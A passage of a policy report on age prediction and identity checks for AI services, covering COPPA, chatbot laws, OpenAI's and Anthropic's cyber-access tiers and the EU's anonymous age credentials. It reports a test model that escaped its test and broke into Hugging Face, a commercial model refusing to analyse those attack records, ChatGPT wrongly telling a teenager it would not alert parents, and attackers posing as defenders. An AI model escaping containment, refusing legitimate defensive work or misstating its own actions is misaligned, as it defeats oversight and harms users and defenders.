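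A person who wants help with self-harm or abuse might hold back if they knew about the system. The strongest relevant evidence comes from medicine. Ford and colleagues played recordings of a doctor's appointment to 562 Californian high-school students (*Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information and Seek Future Health Care*, 1997). About 47% said they would be willing to disclose sensitive information when the doctor promised confidentiality, compared with 39% when the doctor did not mention it. Students were also more willing to return to a doctor who promised complete confidentiality (72%) than to one who explained its limits (62%).

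The students only imagined the appointment, and a chatbot is not a doctor, so the figures cannot be used to predict what ChatGPT's users do. But they suggest that some teenagers hold back when they think an adult may find out. For ChatGPT, that risk comes mainly from parental alerts. If a teenager has linked their account to a parent's, OpenAI can notify the parent about signs of suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder, though it does not show the parent the conversation. In one test on a linked account, ChatGPT told the supposed teenager that it would not contact their parents, even though alerts were switched on. A teenager who later learned about the alerts might well say less next time.

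Adults without a linked parent have less to fear from a wrong guess about their age, but they still have a reason to be vague about self-harm if they suspect that frank questions will get their accounts restricted. Vague questions could get them worse help. In the Michigan interviews with victims of image abuse, a participant had a similar but stronger reason and left details out of a report because an earlier one had led to a ban.

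### The FTC's statement and the chatbot laws

The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires a parent's consent before a company knowingly collects personal data from a child under 13. But to find out that a user is under 13, a company may have to collect a face image or other data from that child. Lueks and colleagues describe the same circular problem in European data-protection law and regard it as unsolved.

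The FTC's *COPPA* enforcement statement of 25 February 2026 removes the problem for companies that run general services. The FTC will not act against them for collecting data without a parent's consent in order to determine age, if they meet these conditions:

- They use the data for nothing else and delete it promptly.
- They share it only with companies that have promised in writing to protect and delete it.
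- They tell parents and children what they collect, and keep it secure.
- They take reasonable steps to choose a method that is likely to be accurate.

The statement counts age inference as a form of age verification, so it covers a system like OpenAI's. However, its first condition, the rule against other uses, probably protects chatbot users less than it seems to. A company collects conversations to run the chatbot, so the rule probably restricts only the data it collects or infers for the age check, not the conversations. The statement also does not help users aged 13 to 17, whom COPPA does not cover.

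Once an age check shows that a user is 11, the company has "actual knowledge" that the user is a child and must follow the rest of COPPA. The FTC adds in its statement that a company can gain this knowledge in other ways. The agency could argue that a chatbot company already has it when a child tells the chatbot their age and gets an answer suited to that age. The commissioners approved the statement 2–0, and the FTC plans to review the COPPA rule itself. The statement applies until the agency publishes final amendments or withdraws it.

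State laws differ on whether protections depend on knowing a user's age. California's companion-chatbot law, in force since January 2026, gives extra protection to users whom the operator knows to be minors, including a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. The law does not require operators to find out who is a minor, so an operator that does more to identify minors takes on more duties. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind users of any age that the companion is not human and to have a procedure for those who express suicidal thoughts. This approach protects children without requiring proof of age, but it could not justify limits that adults would resent.

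The version of the GUARD Act that two senators introduced in October 2025 would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age with more than a typed birth date. EFF criticized a later bill, the CHATBOT Act. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) accepts that Congress should examine how children use AI but objects to imposing a single approach on parents.

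Courts may act sooner. *Age Verification Florida* (2026), a blog post by the face-recognition software vendor CaraComp, reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a court to restrict minors' access to ChatGPT. The court had not ruled by early October.

### The case for asking most people for nothing

The best argument for age prediction is that far fewer people are asked for a selfie or a document. In the first row of the invented example, checking everyone would mean asking 90 million adults, while prediction would mean asking 4.5 million. If half of those asked gave up, 45 million adults would be left with the restricted version if everyone were checked, compared with 2.25 million under prediction. Persona would also hold far fewer selfies and documents at any moment, so a thief could steal fewer.

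Rescorla and colleagues separate services that must keep minors out from services, such as AI chatbots, that only need safer settings for them. People use a chatbot over a long period, so it can correct a wrong guess about age later, which a pornographic site with anonymous visitors cannot do. Teenagers also have less reason to evade a milder version than a ban. This argument is strong for homework help but weak for erotic chat, where one wrong guess exposes a child to what the check should block.

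Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, draws the opposite conclusion from the Common Sense test, which his own institute ran. He wants OpenAI to identify teenagers much faster or require stronger age checks before access, and to limit ChatGPT to adults until its protections work. In the example, a perfect age check before access would catch the one million minors whom prediction misses, but it would also ask another 85.5 million adults for proof of age.

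OpenAI could fix the most embarrassing failure by restricting an account after its user has repeatedly said they are 13. ChatGPT understood the testers well enough to give them answers suited to a 13-year-old, so this rule would need neither 2,000 signals nor a passport. Some adults would be restricted by mistake, perhaps for writing a story in a child's voice, and they would need a way to lift the restriction.

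## Identity checks for access to capable AI models

An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager can ignore the request for a selfie and still use most of the service. Software developers and security researchers have less choice. Since April 2025, OpenAI has withheld some models from organisations unless someone there submits a government ID. OpenAI and Anthropic also ask security professionals to identify themselves before letting their models help with certain work. The companies use these know-your-customer checks to establish a person's identity, not just their age.

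### From sanctions lists to passports

OpenAI first used Persona to check new accounts against more than 100 sanctions and warning lists, and could ask for further proof where it had doubts, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Most users never noticed this check.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a check called Verified Organization for developers who use its models through the API, the interface that connects a model to other software. Someone in the organisation had to submit a government ID from a country where OpenAI offers the API, and the organisation could then use the most advanced models. One ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. Singh (2025) reported OpenAI's warning that some organisations would not qualify. OpenAI said at the time that it added the check because "a small minority of developers" deliberately broke its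 rules.

Some developers suspected another motive. *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, argued that the company wanted to stop rivals from training models on its outputs, a practice called distillation. That is a guess, but the features the check unlocked give it some support. According to the thread, they included image generation, the o3 model and summaries of a model's reasoning. Reasoning summaries would clearly help someone train a competing model but would be of little use to a propagandist. OpenAI may well have wanted to stop both propaganda and distillation.

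Other people in the thread explained why they would not comply. One had gone through a similar check only twice, to see American tax records and to make a large bank transfer, and thought that a chatbot model did not justify a third. A German customer had prepaid for a year of a service built on OpenAI's models and found that only the older ones were available. Posts like these do not show how many developers refused.

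OpenAI has since tightened the rule. The 22 October 2026 version of its help page *API Organization Verification* states that "individuals can verify only one account or organization" and no longer mentions 90 days. A developer with two small companies could have verified both in 2025 by waiting three months. Now a colleague would have to verify the second with their own passport. OpenAI may also ask the business for its legal name, address and registration or tax number, and check them against official records.

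### The same request from a defender and an attacker

The companies' best argument for checking identity comes from computer security. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (5 February 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code. The request can be identical whether it comes from a maintainer who wants to repair the code or an attacker who wants to break in, so a model that judges only the request must refuse both or help both.

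Asking users to explain themselves doesn't distinguish attackers from defenders, because an attacker can claim to be a defender. teiss' *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that attackers have done so, and that this has made AI companies wary of relaxing their safeguards. Facts from outside the conversation, such as the user's identity and employer, can help tell the two apart when the conversation alone can't.

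In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier writes that any doctor knows how to poison someone untraceably and any bridge engineer knows where to put explosives. He argues that few of them use this knowledge to cause harm because the years of training that gave them the skill also taught them a moral code. AI gives people the ability without the training. His argument supports asking about professional standing more than asking for a passport, which identifies its holder but does not show that they have training or permission to test a particular system.

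A verified name still lets a company exclude people on sanctions lists. It also makes a ban harder to evade, since a banned user cannot open another account with the same document. It may deter misuse by people who know that the police could ask for the record.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gave verified users fewer refusals on security work. The company presented identity checks as the alternative to choosing customers by hand. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (14 April 2026), OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" that it would automate over time, and said it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Fouad Matin, a security researcher at the company, told reporters that "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified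 users* (2026). OpenAI was then expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

In practice OpenAI was already choosing who got access. The same April announcement introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less, which was at first available only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. In May the next such model went to defenders of critical infrastructure (OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026)). In September the company said that a small group of testers would get the most advanced security features of Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for its hacking ability (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)). As the models improved, passing an automated check unlocked a smaller share of their capabilities.

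### What OpenAI asks of an individual now

In August 2026 OpenAI divided its trusted access into two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue members can use its general models with fewer restrictions on defensive work. According to The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels*, Red members can also use models made for security and carry out authorised attacks. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reported that the company's ordinary models block most security prompts.

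Only Blue is open to individuals. OpenAI's instructions of 21 November 2026 take an applicant, who must be at least 18 and have a paid plan, through these steps:

1. Turn on Advanced Account Security and register two secure ways to sign in, at least one of them a physical security key.
2. Save the recovery keys and sign in again. Passwords and codes sent by text or email no longer work.
3. Complete the identity check.
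4. Choose the physical key to use for Daybreak, and wait for the result.

Persona runs the identity check, which uses a government ID and signals such as the condition of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI announced that members would need a physical key from 1 September 2026, but its November help pages give existing members until 1 October.

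The identity check creates a risk, because a thief who takes over a verified OpenAI account inherits its permissions. The security key guards against this by holding a secret that never leaves the device, so a thief who tricks a researcher into revealing a password still can't log in. The key reveals hardly anything about the user. OpenAI learns from it which model of key it is, but not the user's name or face. The main drawbacks are the key's price and the risk of losing it. Users who lose all their keys and recovery codes may lose the account for good.

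In its table of 30 November 2026, OpenAI promises Blue members who complete these steps fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and several older models. But on the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, they get the same safeguards as someone who never sent a passport.

### Anthropic's two checks

Anthropic also checks identities in two ways. The first can apply to ordinary Claude users. According to the 30 August 2026 version of its help page *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. Users need a physical government ID and a phone with a camera, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not list the capabilities, so users cannot know beforehand which request will lead to the check.

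The second is the Cyber Verification Program, which resembles Daybreak. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic replaced the program's original single level of access with three. The table summarises them from the 2 December version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Proof, besides identity | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real | A description of the work and basic account security | Two days |
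| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Evidence of professional standing, background checks on staff | Two weeks, and currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Authority to test such systems, and a list of work the lower tier blocks | None, because the US government takes part in the review |

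The Red Team tier comes closest to checking what Schneier thinks matters. A security firm can qualify with a recognised testing accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without those needs a business registration at least a year old, so a new one would have to wait. It also needs public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report or client reference. All this is better evidence than a passport that an applicant does honest security work, and most of it concerns the firm.

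The programme doesn't loosen Anthropic's safeguards on biological research in any tier, so a hospital virologist who passes the check gets no fewer refusals on questions about viruses. The companies' argument applies to biology too, since a vaccine researcher and a poisoner may ask similar questions. But a software flaw can usually be patched once somebody finds it, which gives defenders a reason to want the most dangerous answers quickly. Biological weaknesses can less often be fixed this way, and Anthropic may think the benefit to defenders doesn't justify the risk.

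### Who holds the documents

OpenAI and Anthropic both use an outside company, Persona, to check users' identities, so a security researcher who joins both companies' programmes gives Persona a passport twice. Some of Persona's files were found exposed online in February 2026.

| Check, and date of the help page | What the applicant sends | How long the vendor keeps it | What an applicant can do after a refusal |
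|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI organisations, 22 October 2026 | Physical ID, a selfie if asked, sometimes business records | Not stated there | Try again or appeal only if OpenAI offers it |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue, November 2026 | Physical ID and other identity checks | Not stated there | Try again only if OpenAI offers it |
| Claude accounts, 30 August 2026 | Physical ID, perhaps a live selfie | Anthropic sets the limit but does not state it there | Several attempts, then a form that goes to staff |
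| Anthropic's security programme, 2 December 2026 | The same, plus evidence for the higher tiers | Not stated there | Apply again after seven days |

The 2025 forum thread gives one clue to the missing retention periods. Its author quoted Persona's privacy policy, which said Persona destroyed face scans when the check ended or within three years of the person's last contact, depending on its customer's instructions. The author inferred that Persona kept the ID photographs indefinitely. The quoted passage sets no limit for them, but OpenAI's instructions might. Persona deletes the images from ChatGPT's age checks within seven days, so a short limit is possible.

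Anthropic explains more about who can see the images. It says that Persona holds them, that Anthropic staff can view them there, for instance to review an appeal, and that Anthropic does not copy them or use them to train models. On 26 August 2026 it told users that Persona must "delete it in line with the retention limits we've set". By 30 August Anthropic had removed that sentence and referred to "fraud prevention partners" where it had named only Persona, so users who verified that day agreed to a longer list of recipients than those who verified on 26 August. Anthropic added checks on businesses in the same revision, which may explain the plural.

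Members of the security programme also give up some confidentiality about their work. The December version requires them to let Anthropic retain data from their use of Claude to look for misuse, unless their organisation has an exemption. A security team's conversations may describe unrepaired flaws in its employer's systems, and a thief could do more harm with those conversations than with the team's passports. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. OpenAI keeps Daybreak approval separate from its retention settings, but in April 2026 it warned that users of its more permissive models might face limits on zero data retention.

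### Who cannot get through

Both companies require a physical document. Anthropic's page of 30 August 2026 excludes "Digital or mobile IDs (such as mobile driver's licenses)", along with photocopies, temporary paper IDs and student cards, and OpenAI's rules are similar. An adult in Louisiana can use the state's digital ID to access a pornographic site but not to get verified for Claude. A picture of a screen is probably easier to fake than a plastic card, but the rule also requires users to provide the kind of proof that reveals the most about them.

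Other people are excluded because of where they are. OpenAI accepts IDs only from the countries and territories on its list, and warns on its troubleshooting page of 16 November 2026 that Daybreak "isn't available in every region". The company has also been tightening its limits on high-risk organisations and places, according to SecurityBrief. Anthropic's 26 August version listed opening an account from an unsupported location as one reason a user might lose the account after verifying, so a person there could send a passport and still lose access. Anthropic has since shortened that list of reasons, without saying whether the rule changed.

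On 24 October 2026 Anthropic also explained why an organisation might not get access to its security programme. It said it considered the laws where an applicant operates, the risk that somebody could pass the capabilities on and "the risk that access could be compelled", presumably by a government. It was more cautious about firms that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police forces. These reasons concern an applicant's circumstances more than its conduct, and an applicant could not change them by submitting documents. By 2 December the explanation was no longer on the page, so a firm that Anthropic turns down is less likely to work out why.

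People who hunt for flaws in return for rewards, or who maintain free software that large companies rely on, often work alone, and both companies let independent researchers apply only for the lowest tier. Someone who has reported serious flaws for ten years cannot get Red Team Access as an individual, while a newly hired tester at an approved firm can, once the firm has done a background check. The companies have a reason to favour organisations, which can supervise their staff, control their computers and lose a contract if something goes wrong. But the rule excludes independent researchers from the higher tiers regardless of what they can prove about themselves.

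Some people have the right document and still fail verification. OpenAI's page of 22 October 2026 states that "Verification results cannot be manually overridden" and that no further details about a decision are available. A developer posting on OpenAI's forum as ryanlldridge had sent a screen capture of an ID, which OpenAI rejected. When the developer tried to start again, the system reported that verification was not available to the organisation, so one honest mistake had apparently used up the only attempt.

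Passing Persona's identity check is not always enough to get access. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a forum user who claimed to be a security researcher at a very large company said that Anthropic's programme admitted them at once, but OpenAI refused them even though Persona had accepted their documents. The account is anonymous and may leave out something that OpenAI knew. If it is true, the difference lay in the companies' own rules, since both use Persona.

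### The access that vanished in August

Five researchers told TechCrunch that OpenAI had withdrawn their trusted access in August 2026, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*. OpenAI blamed a technical error and told one of them that month that "this was an issue on our end". It asked those affected to verify their identity again.

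Some users who lost access did not regain it by reapplying. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a forum user described having access for more than a month, losing it without warning, and reapplying as OpenAI's support staff advised. The new check found the account ineligible. Support staff then said they could not restore the earlier result or change the new one. Others in the thread reported the same sequence.

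On its help page of 16 November 2026, OpenAI apologises: "This was our error, and we're sorry for the disruption." It adds that it will judge new applications under its current requirements, and that applying again does not guarantee approval. The faulty process may have let in people who should not have passed, in which case some of the later refusals were correct. OpenAI describes a fault in verification but does not say whether it wrongly accepted or rejected people. Either way, people who had done everything OpenAI asked had to send their documents again because of its mistake, and those it then refused had no one who could review the decision.

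### When the government chose the customers

The companies tell applicants what to prepare for their identity checks. In June 2026 the US government had a say in who could use three new models, but it published no list of what applicants should prepare.

Days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using them. The company took both models offline (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press). Anthropic probably did not know the nationality of most of its users, so to obey the order and keep the models running, it would have had to ask every user, including Americans, for a passport.

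On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 again to what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer of the two, stayed offline. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers that the administration had approved. OpenAI did not name them, and said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

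Officials were reacting to Anthropic's warning earlier in the year that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding flaws that hackers could use. They were also responding to Amazon's more recent report of a weakness in Fable's safeguards, and the administration worried that people in China would get hold of Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*.

Many security professionals thought the response was wrong. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, organised an open letter that nearly 150 security leaders signed. He had reviewed Amazon's analysis and found that any risk it showed was also present in other publicly available models, including Chinese ones. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had also seen the findings and said they concerned requests meant for defensive work. Lori Trahan,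 a Democratic member of Congress, objected that month to officials deciding company by company: "No law. No process. No oversight."

A government may know about threats a company cannot see, and it has a legitimate interest in what the country exports. But nationality is a crude test of danger. The June order would have shut out the security team of a German hospital and let in an American criminal, and it gave nobody a way to show they deserved an exception. The administration has since run a "trusted partner" programme for companies that want the newest models before their public release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as one of the most sought-after privileges in American business.

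The June limits later changed. By 2 December, individuals whom Anthropic had approved for Defense Access could use Mythos 5.2 on an ordinary paid plan. The government still helps review every application for the Specialized tier.

### Researchers who use models without checks

If a company refuses security researchers access to its model, they can turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Nobody can require a passport from these users or switch off their copies.

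In July 2026 an OpenAI model, with its safeguards removed for a test, got out of the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *When guardrails go wrong* reports that when Hugging Face's staff gave records of the attack to a commercial model for analysis, it refused on safety grounds. They switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* adds that the switch delayed their response.

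Clement Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, concluded that month that "all defenders (not just a few selected ones) everywhere need more powerful models". His company distributes open models, so his view is unsurprising, but the complaint is common. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that defenders have met high refusal rates on the leading models, and OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* reports that the limits are hindering legitimate work.

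The episode can also support vetting, because a company that already has approval should meet fewer refusals when it is under attack. But the company needs that approval before the attack. Anthropic aims to decide on its lowest tier in two days and on the next in two weeks, and most of the damage in a break-in may be done by then. No check on customers could have stopped this particular attack, since it came from a model that its own developer was testing.

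Substitution also limits what a check can achieve. Suppose, as an invented example, that 9,800 defenders and 200 attackers want a model's help to exploit software flaws. If 60% of the defenders and 10% of the attackers apply and pass, the company helps 5,880 defenders and 20 attackers. The other 3,920 defenders and 180 attackers do not get its help.

| | Defenders without help | Attackers without help |
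|---|---|---|
| The company refuses everyone | 9,800 | 200 |
| It helps those who pass the check | 3,920 | 180 |
| It helps those who pass, and an open model serves three quarters of the rest | 980 | 45 |
| It helps everyone | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows show the companies' view. Without the check, they would refuse such requests, so it restores help to 5,880 defenders but also gives help to 20 attackers. Critics start from the last row, where the check takes help away from 3,920 defenders to stop 180 attackers. Much of the disagreement over these programmes comes from the choice of baseline. The critics' baseline suits the 2025 check on organisations better, since developers had been using OpenAI's models without showing a passport.

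The third row shows the effect of open models, which reduce the harm to honest researchers and the obstacle to attackers in the same proportion. The check still leaves about 22 defenders without help for each attacker it stops, but it now stops only 45 attackers, and the vendor still holds at least 5,900 identity documents. The ratio would get worse if defenders found it harder than attackers to switch to open models, because some employers forbid their staff to use Chinese models.

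### Whether the checks have reduced misuse

OpenAI's three announcements of the trusted access programme, from February, April and May 2026, give no figure for misuse that the checks prevented, and neither does Anthropic's programme page. In April, OpenAI did publish the number of participants and said its tool Codex Security had helped repair more than 3,000 serious flaws. Those repairs are a real benefit of capable models, but they don't show that asking for a passport kept dangerous people from using the models.

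The companies could measure part of this and report how often verified members misused the models compared with other users, and how many members they expelled. A high misuse rate among members would be strong evidence that the check fails, but a low rate would not prove that the check caused it, since honest people are more likely to apply. Anthropic requires members to let it keep their data, which gives it most of what it would need to measure this.

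For now the case for these checks rests on reasoning, and its strength depends on how far the restricted models are ahead of those that anyone can download. In its February 2026 announcement, OpenAI predicted that many models capable of security work would soon be widely available, some of them open-weight, and said it wanted defenders to have its best ones first. On that account, the check gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools. A researcher who spends part of that time waiting for a review, or trying to regain a withdrawn approval, loses some of the advantage the check was meant to provide.

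## The European age-verification app and anonymous credentials

A security researcher who joins both OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes sends Persona the same passport twice. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has built a phone app that should make such repetition unnecessary for age checks. Users show a document once, and the app then confirms only that they are over 18 to any website that requires proof of age. The app relies on anonymous credentials, so it is a practical test of whether people can prove a fact about themselves without handing over the document that contains it.

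### From blueprint to pilot

According to the European Commission's *The EU approach to age verification*, the Commission published a blueprint on 14 July 2025 and on 15 April 2026 declared the app ready for countries to adapt. Two technology companies, Scytáles and T-Systems, developed it under contract. Five countries tried the first version, and a second version in October 2025 let users enrol with a passport or identity card. By September 2026 the seven pilot countries were Cyprus, Denmark, France, Greece, Ireland, Italy and Spain. The Commission aims to cover the whole EU by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026).

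The app is a stopgap for the EU Digital Identity Wallet, a phone app for official documents that all member states are due to offer by the end of 2026. Officials call the age app the "mini wallet". It uses the wallet's technical standards, and countries can release it separately or build it into their wallets. Because the wallet can also prove who its holder is, websites must register before they can read it. Any website can ask the age app for proof without registering, but a dishonest site can learn only that the user is over 18.

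On 29 April 2026 the European Commission recommended that governments offer the app by 31 December, though they are free to ignore this, as PPC Land, a marketing news site, pointed out. Countries that adopt the app choose their own issuers and run their own versions, but they may not alter the privacy features. The published code is a demonstration, and the Commission's *Threat Model*, which lists 24 ways the system could fail, leaves many protections for each country's developers to add. The app may therefore be safer in some countries than in others.

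Reuters contrasts this with Australia, which left platforms to find their own methods. In a test there, platforms did not ask for proof of age from any of 50 accounts registered with an age of 16. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that with the app available to platforms, "there are no more excuses".

### How the phone proves an age

A digital signature is a long number that an issuer computes from a statement using a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. The app uses signatures in this way:

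1. The user proves their age to an issuer that the country has approved, such as a bank, a post office or a digital identity provider.
2. The issuer signs a batch of statements, each saying only that this person is over 18. The Commission recommends 30 to a batch, valid for three months at most.
3. The phone stores the statements and ties each one to a secret key, which it keeps in secure hardware if it has any.
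4. A website that needs proof sends the phone a challenge, a random number it has never used before.
5. The app shows which site is asking. The user approves with a PIN, a fingerprint or a face scan, and the phone sends one statement in a response that includes the challenge.
6. The site checks the signature against an EU list of approved issuers and lets the user in. The app deletes the statement.

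The challenge prevents anyone who recorded an earlier response from reusing it. The site checks the signature without contacting the issuer, so the issuer does not learn which site its customer visited.

How much the issuer learns at the start depends on how the user enrols. According to the European Commission's *Operational, Security, Product, and Architecture Specifications*, a national electronic identity scheme sends the issuer the user's date of birth, while a bank already has it. If the user enrols with a passport, the app reads the document, compares the portrait with a live picture of the user's face, and sends the issuer no personal information. People can also enrol in person, for instance at a notary's office, and collect a code to scan into the app.

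### How a signature can track its owner

A signed statement that someone is over 18 contains no name, but its signature is unique. If the phone showed the same statement everywhere, the signature would work like a customer number. Suppose Anna's signature ends in 4471. A wine shop that delivers to her home records 4471 beside her name, and a pornographic site records 4471 without a name. Anyone who obtains both records can tell that Anna visited the site.

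Single-use statements prevent this. Anna's phone holds 30 statements, each with a different signature, so the wine shop receives signature 4471 and the pornographic site receives 9026. Two sites that compare their data cannot link the statements to one person, as the Danish Agency for Digital Government explains in its guide to Denmark's version. This property is called unlinkability. The issuer must also avoid stamping a batch with the exact second of signing, because 30 statements marked 14:32:07 would be easy to match. The Commission tells issuers to use the same hour, minute and second on every statement they issue.

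But the issuer produced all 30 signatures and could have kept a list. If the pornographic site passed it 9026, the issuer could look up Anna. Lueks and colleagues therefore conclude that batches hide users from sites that share data with each other, but not from an issuer that works with a site. The Commission rates the risk as low, assuming that issuers take the required precautions. It says issuers do not have to keep permanent records, but Anna cannot check whether hers does.

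Batches can also run out, because thirty statements over three months allow an average of one check every three days, and a site has to ask again each time it does not recognise a returning visitor. The Commission lets sites store the result in a user's account, which uses fewer statements but gives the site a history of the user's visits. Lueks and colleagues warn that age checks push both sites and users towards accounts, even on pornographic sites where people used to browse without one.

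### Proving that a signature exists

With a zero-knowledge proof, the phone proves only that it holds a signature and never shows the signature itself, so the issuer has nothing to recognise. The mathematics of a full credential is long, but a small example shows the main idea. Every calculation in the example keeps only the remainder after division by 23.

Anna has a secret number, 7. She calculates 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13, and publishes the 13. With numbers this small, anyone could find the 7 by trial and error, but real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work backwards. Anna proves that she knows the secret as follows:

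1. She picks a random number, 4, and sends the remainder of 2⁴, which is 16.
2. The site sends a random challenge, 3.
3. Anna calculates 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic, so she can subtract 22 and send 3.
4. The site calculates 2³, which is 8, and 16 × 13³, which also leaves 8. The two match, so the site accepts the proof.

They match because 2 to the power of 4 + 3 × 7 equals 2⁴ × (2⁷)³, and the site already has 2⁴ and 2⁷ as 16 and 13. The random 4 hides the 7 in Anna's answer. Someone who didn't know the 7 could pass only by knowing the challenge in advance, choosing an answer, and calculating an opening number to fit it.

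Anna has proved that she knows the secret behind 13, but sites could track her by the number 13 as easily as by a signature. Suppose the issuer has checked both Anna and Ben, whose public number is 9, and publishes the two numbers as belonging to adults. Anna now has to prove that she knows the secret behind one of them, without showing which. She doesn't know Ben's secret, so she fakes his half with the trick just described. She decides in advance on a challenge of 2 and an answer of 8, which gives her an opening number of 6. For her own half she sends 16, as before. The site replies with a single challenge of 5, and the challenges for the two halves must add up to it. Ben's is already 2, so Anna has to answer a challenge of 3 for her own half.

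| Public number | Opening number | Share of the challenge | Answer | The site's check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (Anna) | 16 | 3 | 3 | 2³ and 16 × 13³ both leave 8 |
| 9 (Ben) | 6 | 2 | 8 | 2⁸ and 6 × 9² both leave 3 |

Both halves pass, and the shares add up to 5. The site can tell that one of the two adults is there, but not which half is fake. Anna could not have faked both, because the site chose the 5 only after she sent 16 and 6. The issuer knows both people's names but would learn no more from these numbers than the site does. Anna uses new random numbers on her next visit, so the site cannot tell whether she or Ben came the first time.

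A person hidden among millions is much better protected than one hidden among two. Full credentials usually work without a public list. The phone proves that it has an approved issuer's signature on the words "over 18" without revealing the signature. Cryptographers published schemes of this kind, such as Idemix and U-Prove, in the early 2000s, and others have since examined them closely. In 2025 Google proposed building the proof directly from the signed data in a modern passport or identity card, with no separate issuer. Lueks and colleagues consider that design highly complex and say experts have not yet verified it.

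The Commission's specification for the EU app relies on batches of credentials at first and says only that it will consider zero-knowledge proofs, although commentators often describe the app as using them. The threat model covers both methods. According to the Commission's technical profile, developers have not yet built every function it describes, so a citizen's protection may depend on the version their country releases.

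### What each party learns

The table follows the specification and the threat model, and assumes that everyone builds the system as described.

| Party | With single-use statements | With a zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The user's age and usually their identity, except when they enrol with a passport; the sites visited only if a site passes on a used statement | The same at enrolment, but it cannot recognise the user even with a site's help |
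| Website | That the user is over 18, and which issuer signed | That the user is over 18, with no signature to compare with other sites |
| Phone maker | That the user has the app; it could also see requests that pass through its system | The same |
| Eavesdropper | At most that the phone contacted the site, because the phone encrypts its answer | The same |

The threat model assumes that the phone's operating system and browser are trustworthy. Apple and Google supply most of both, so this offers little reassurance to users who worry about those companies. Neither method hides the user's IP address from the site, and a careless website could expose the address to outside companies, as Yoti's checks do.

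### Double anonymity in France

France's rules for pornographic sites already included a similar idea called double anonymity, in which the site does not learn who the user is and the company checking the user's age does not learn which site they are visiting. The French regulator, Arcom, requires sites to offer at least one method that works this way and forbids them to link the result to a user's account. The ban on linking removes the temptation that worries Lueks and colleagues, but users have to prove their age more often.

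The EU app with single-use statements meets the French definition of double anonymity, which concerns what each party learns separately. Single-use statements do not prevent an issuer and a site from combining their records, but zero-knowledge proofs do, so they offer more protection than the definition requires.

*X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, 2026) studied 154 adult websites in four countries and found age checks on 69 sites in Britain, 38 in France, 7 in Germany and 4 in Italy. Germany's law is more than 20 years old, so time alone did not make sites obey it. Many sites offered double anonymity, but users had no way to verify it. None of the sites used national electronic identity schemes, one of the main ways to enrol in the EU app. The researchers judged most of the checks unreliable.

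The EU app has the advantage of public code, which outsiders can check for undisclosed data sharing. They cannot inspect an issuer's servers, but with a zero-knowledge proof they would not need to, because even an issuer that kept every record could not identify a visitor.

### The faults of April 2026

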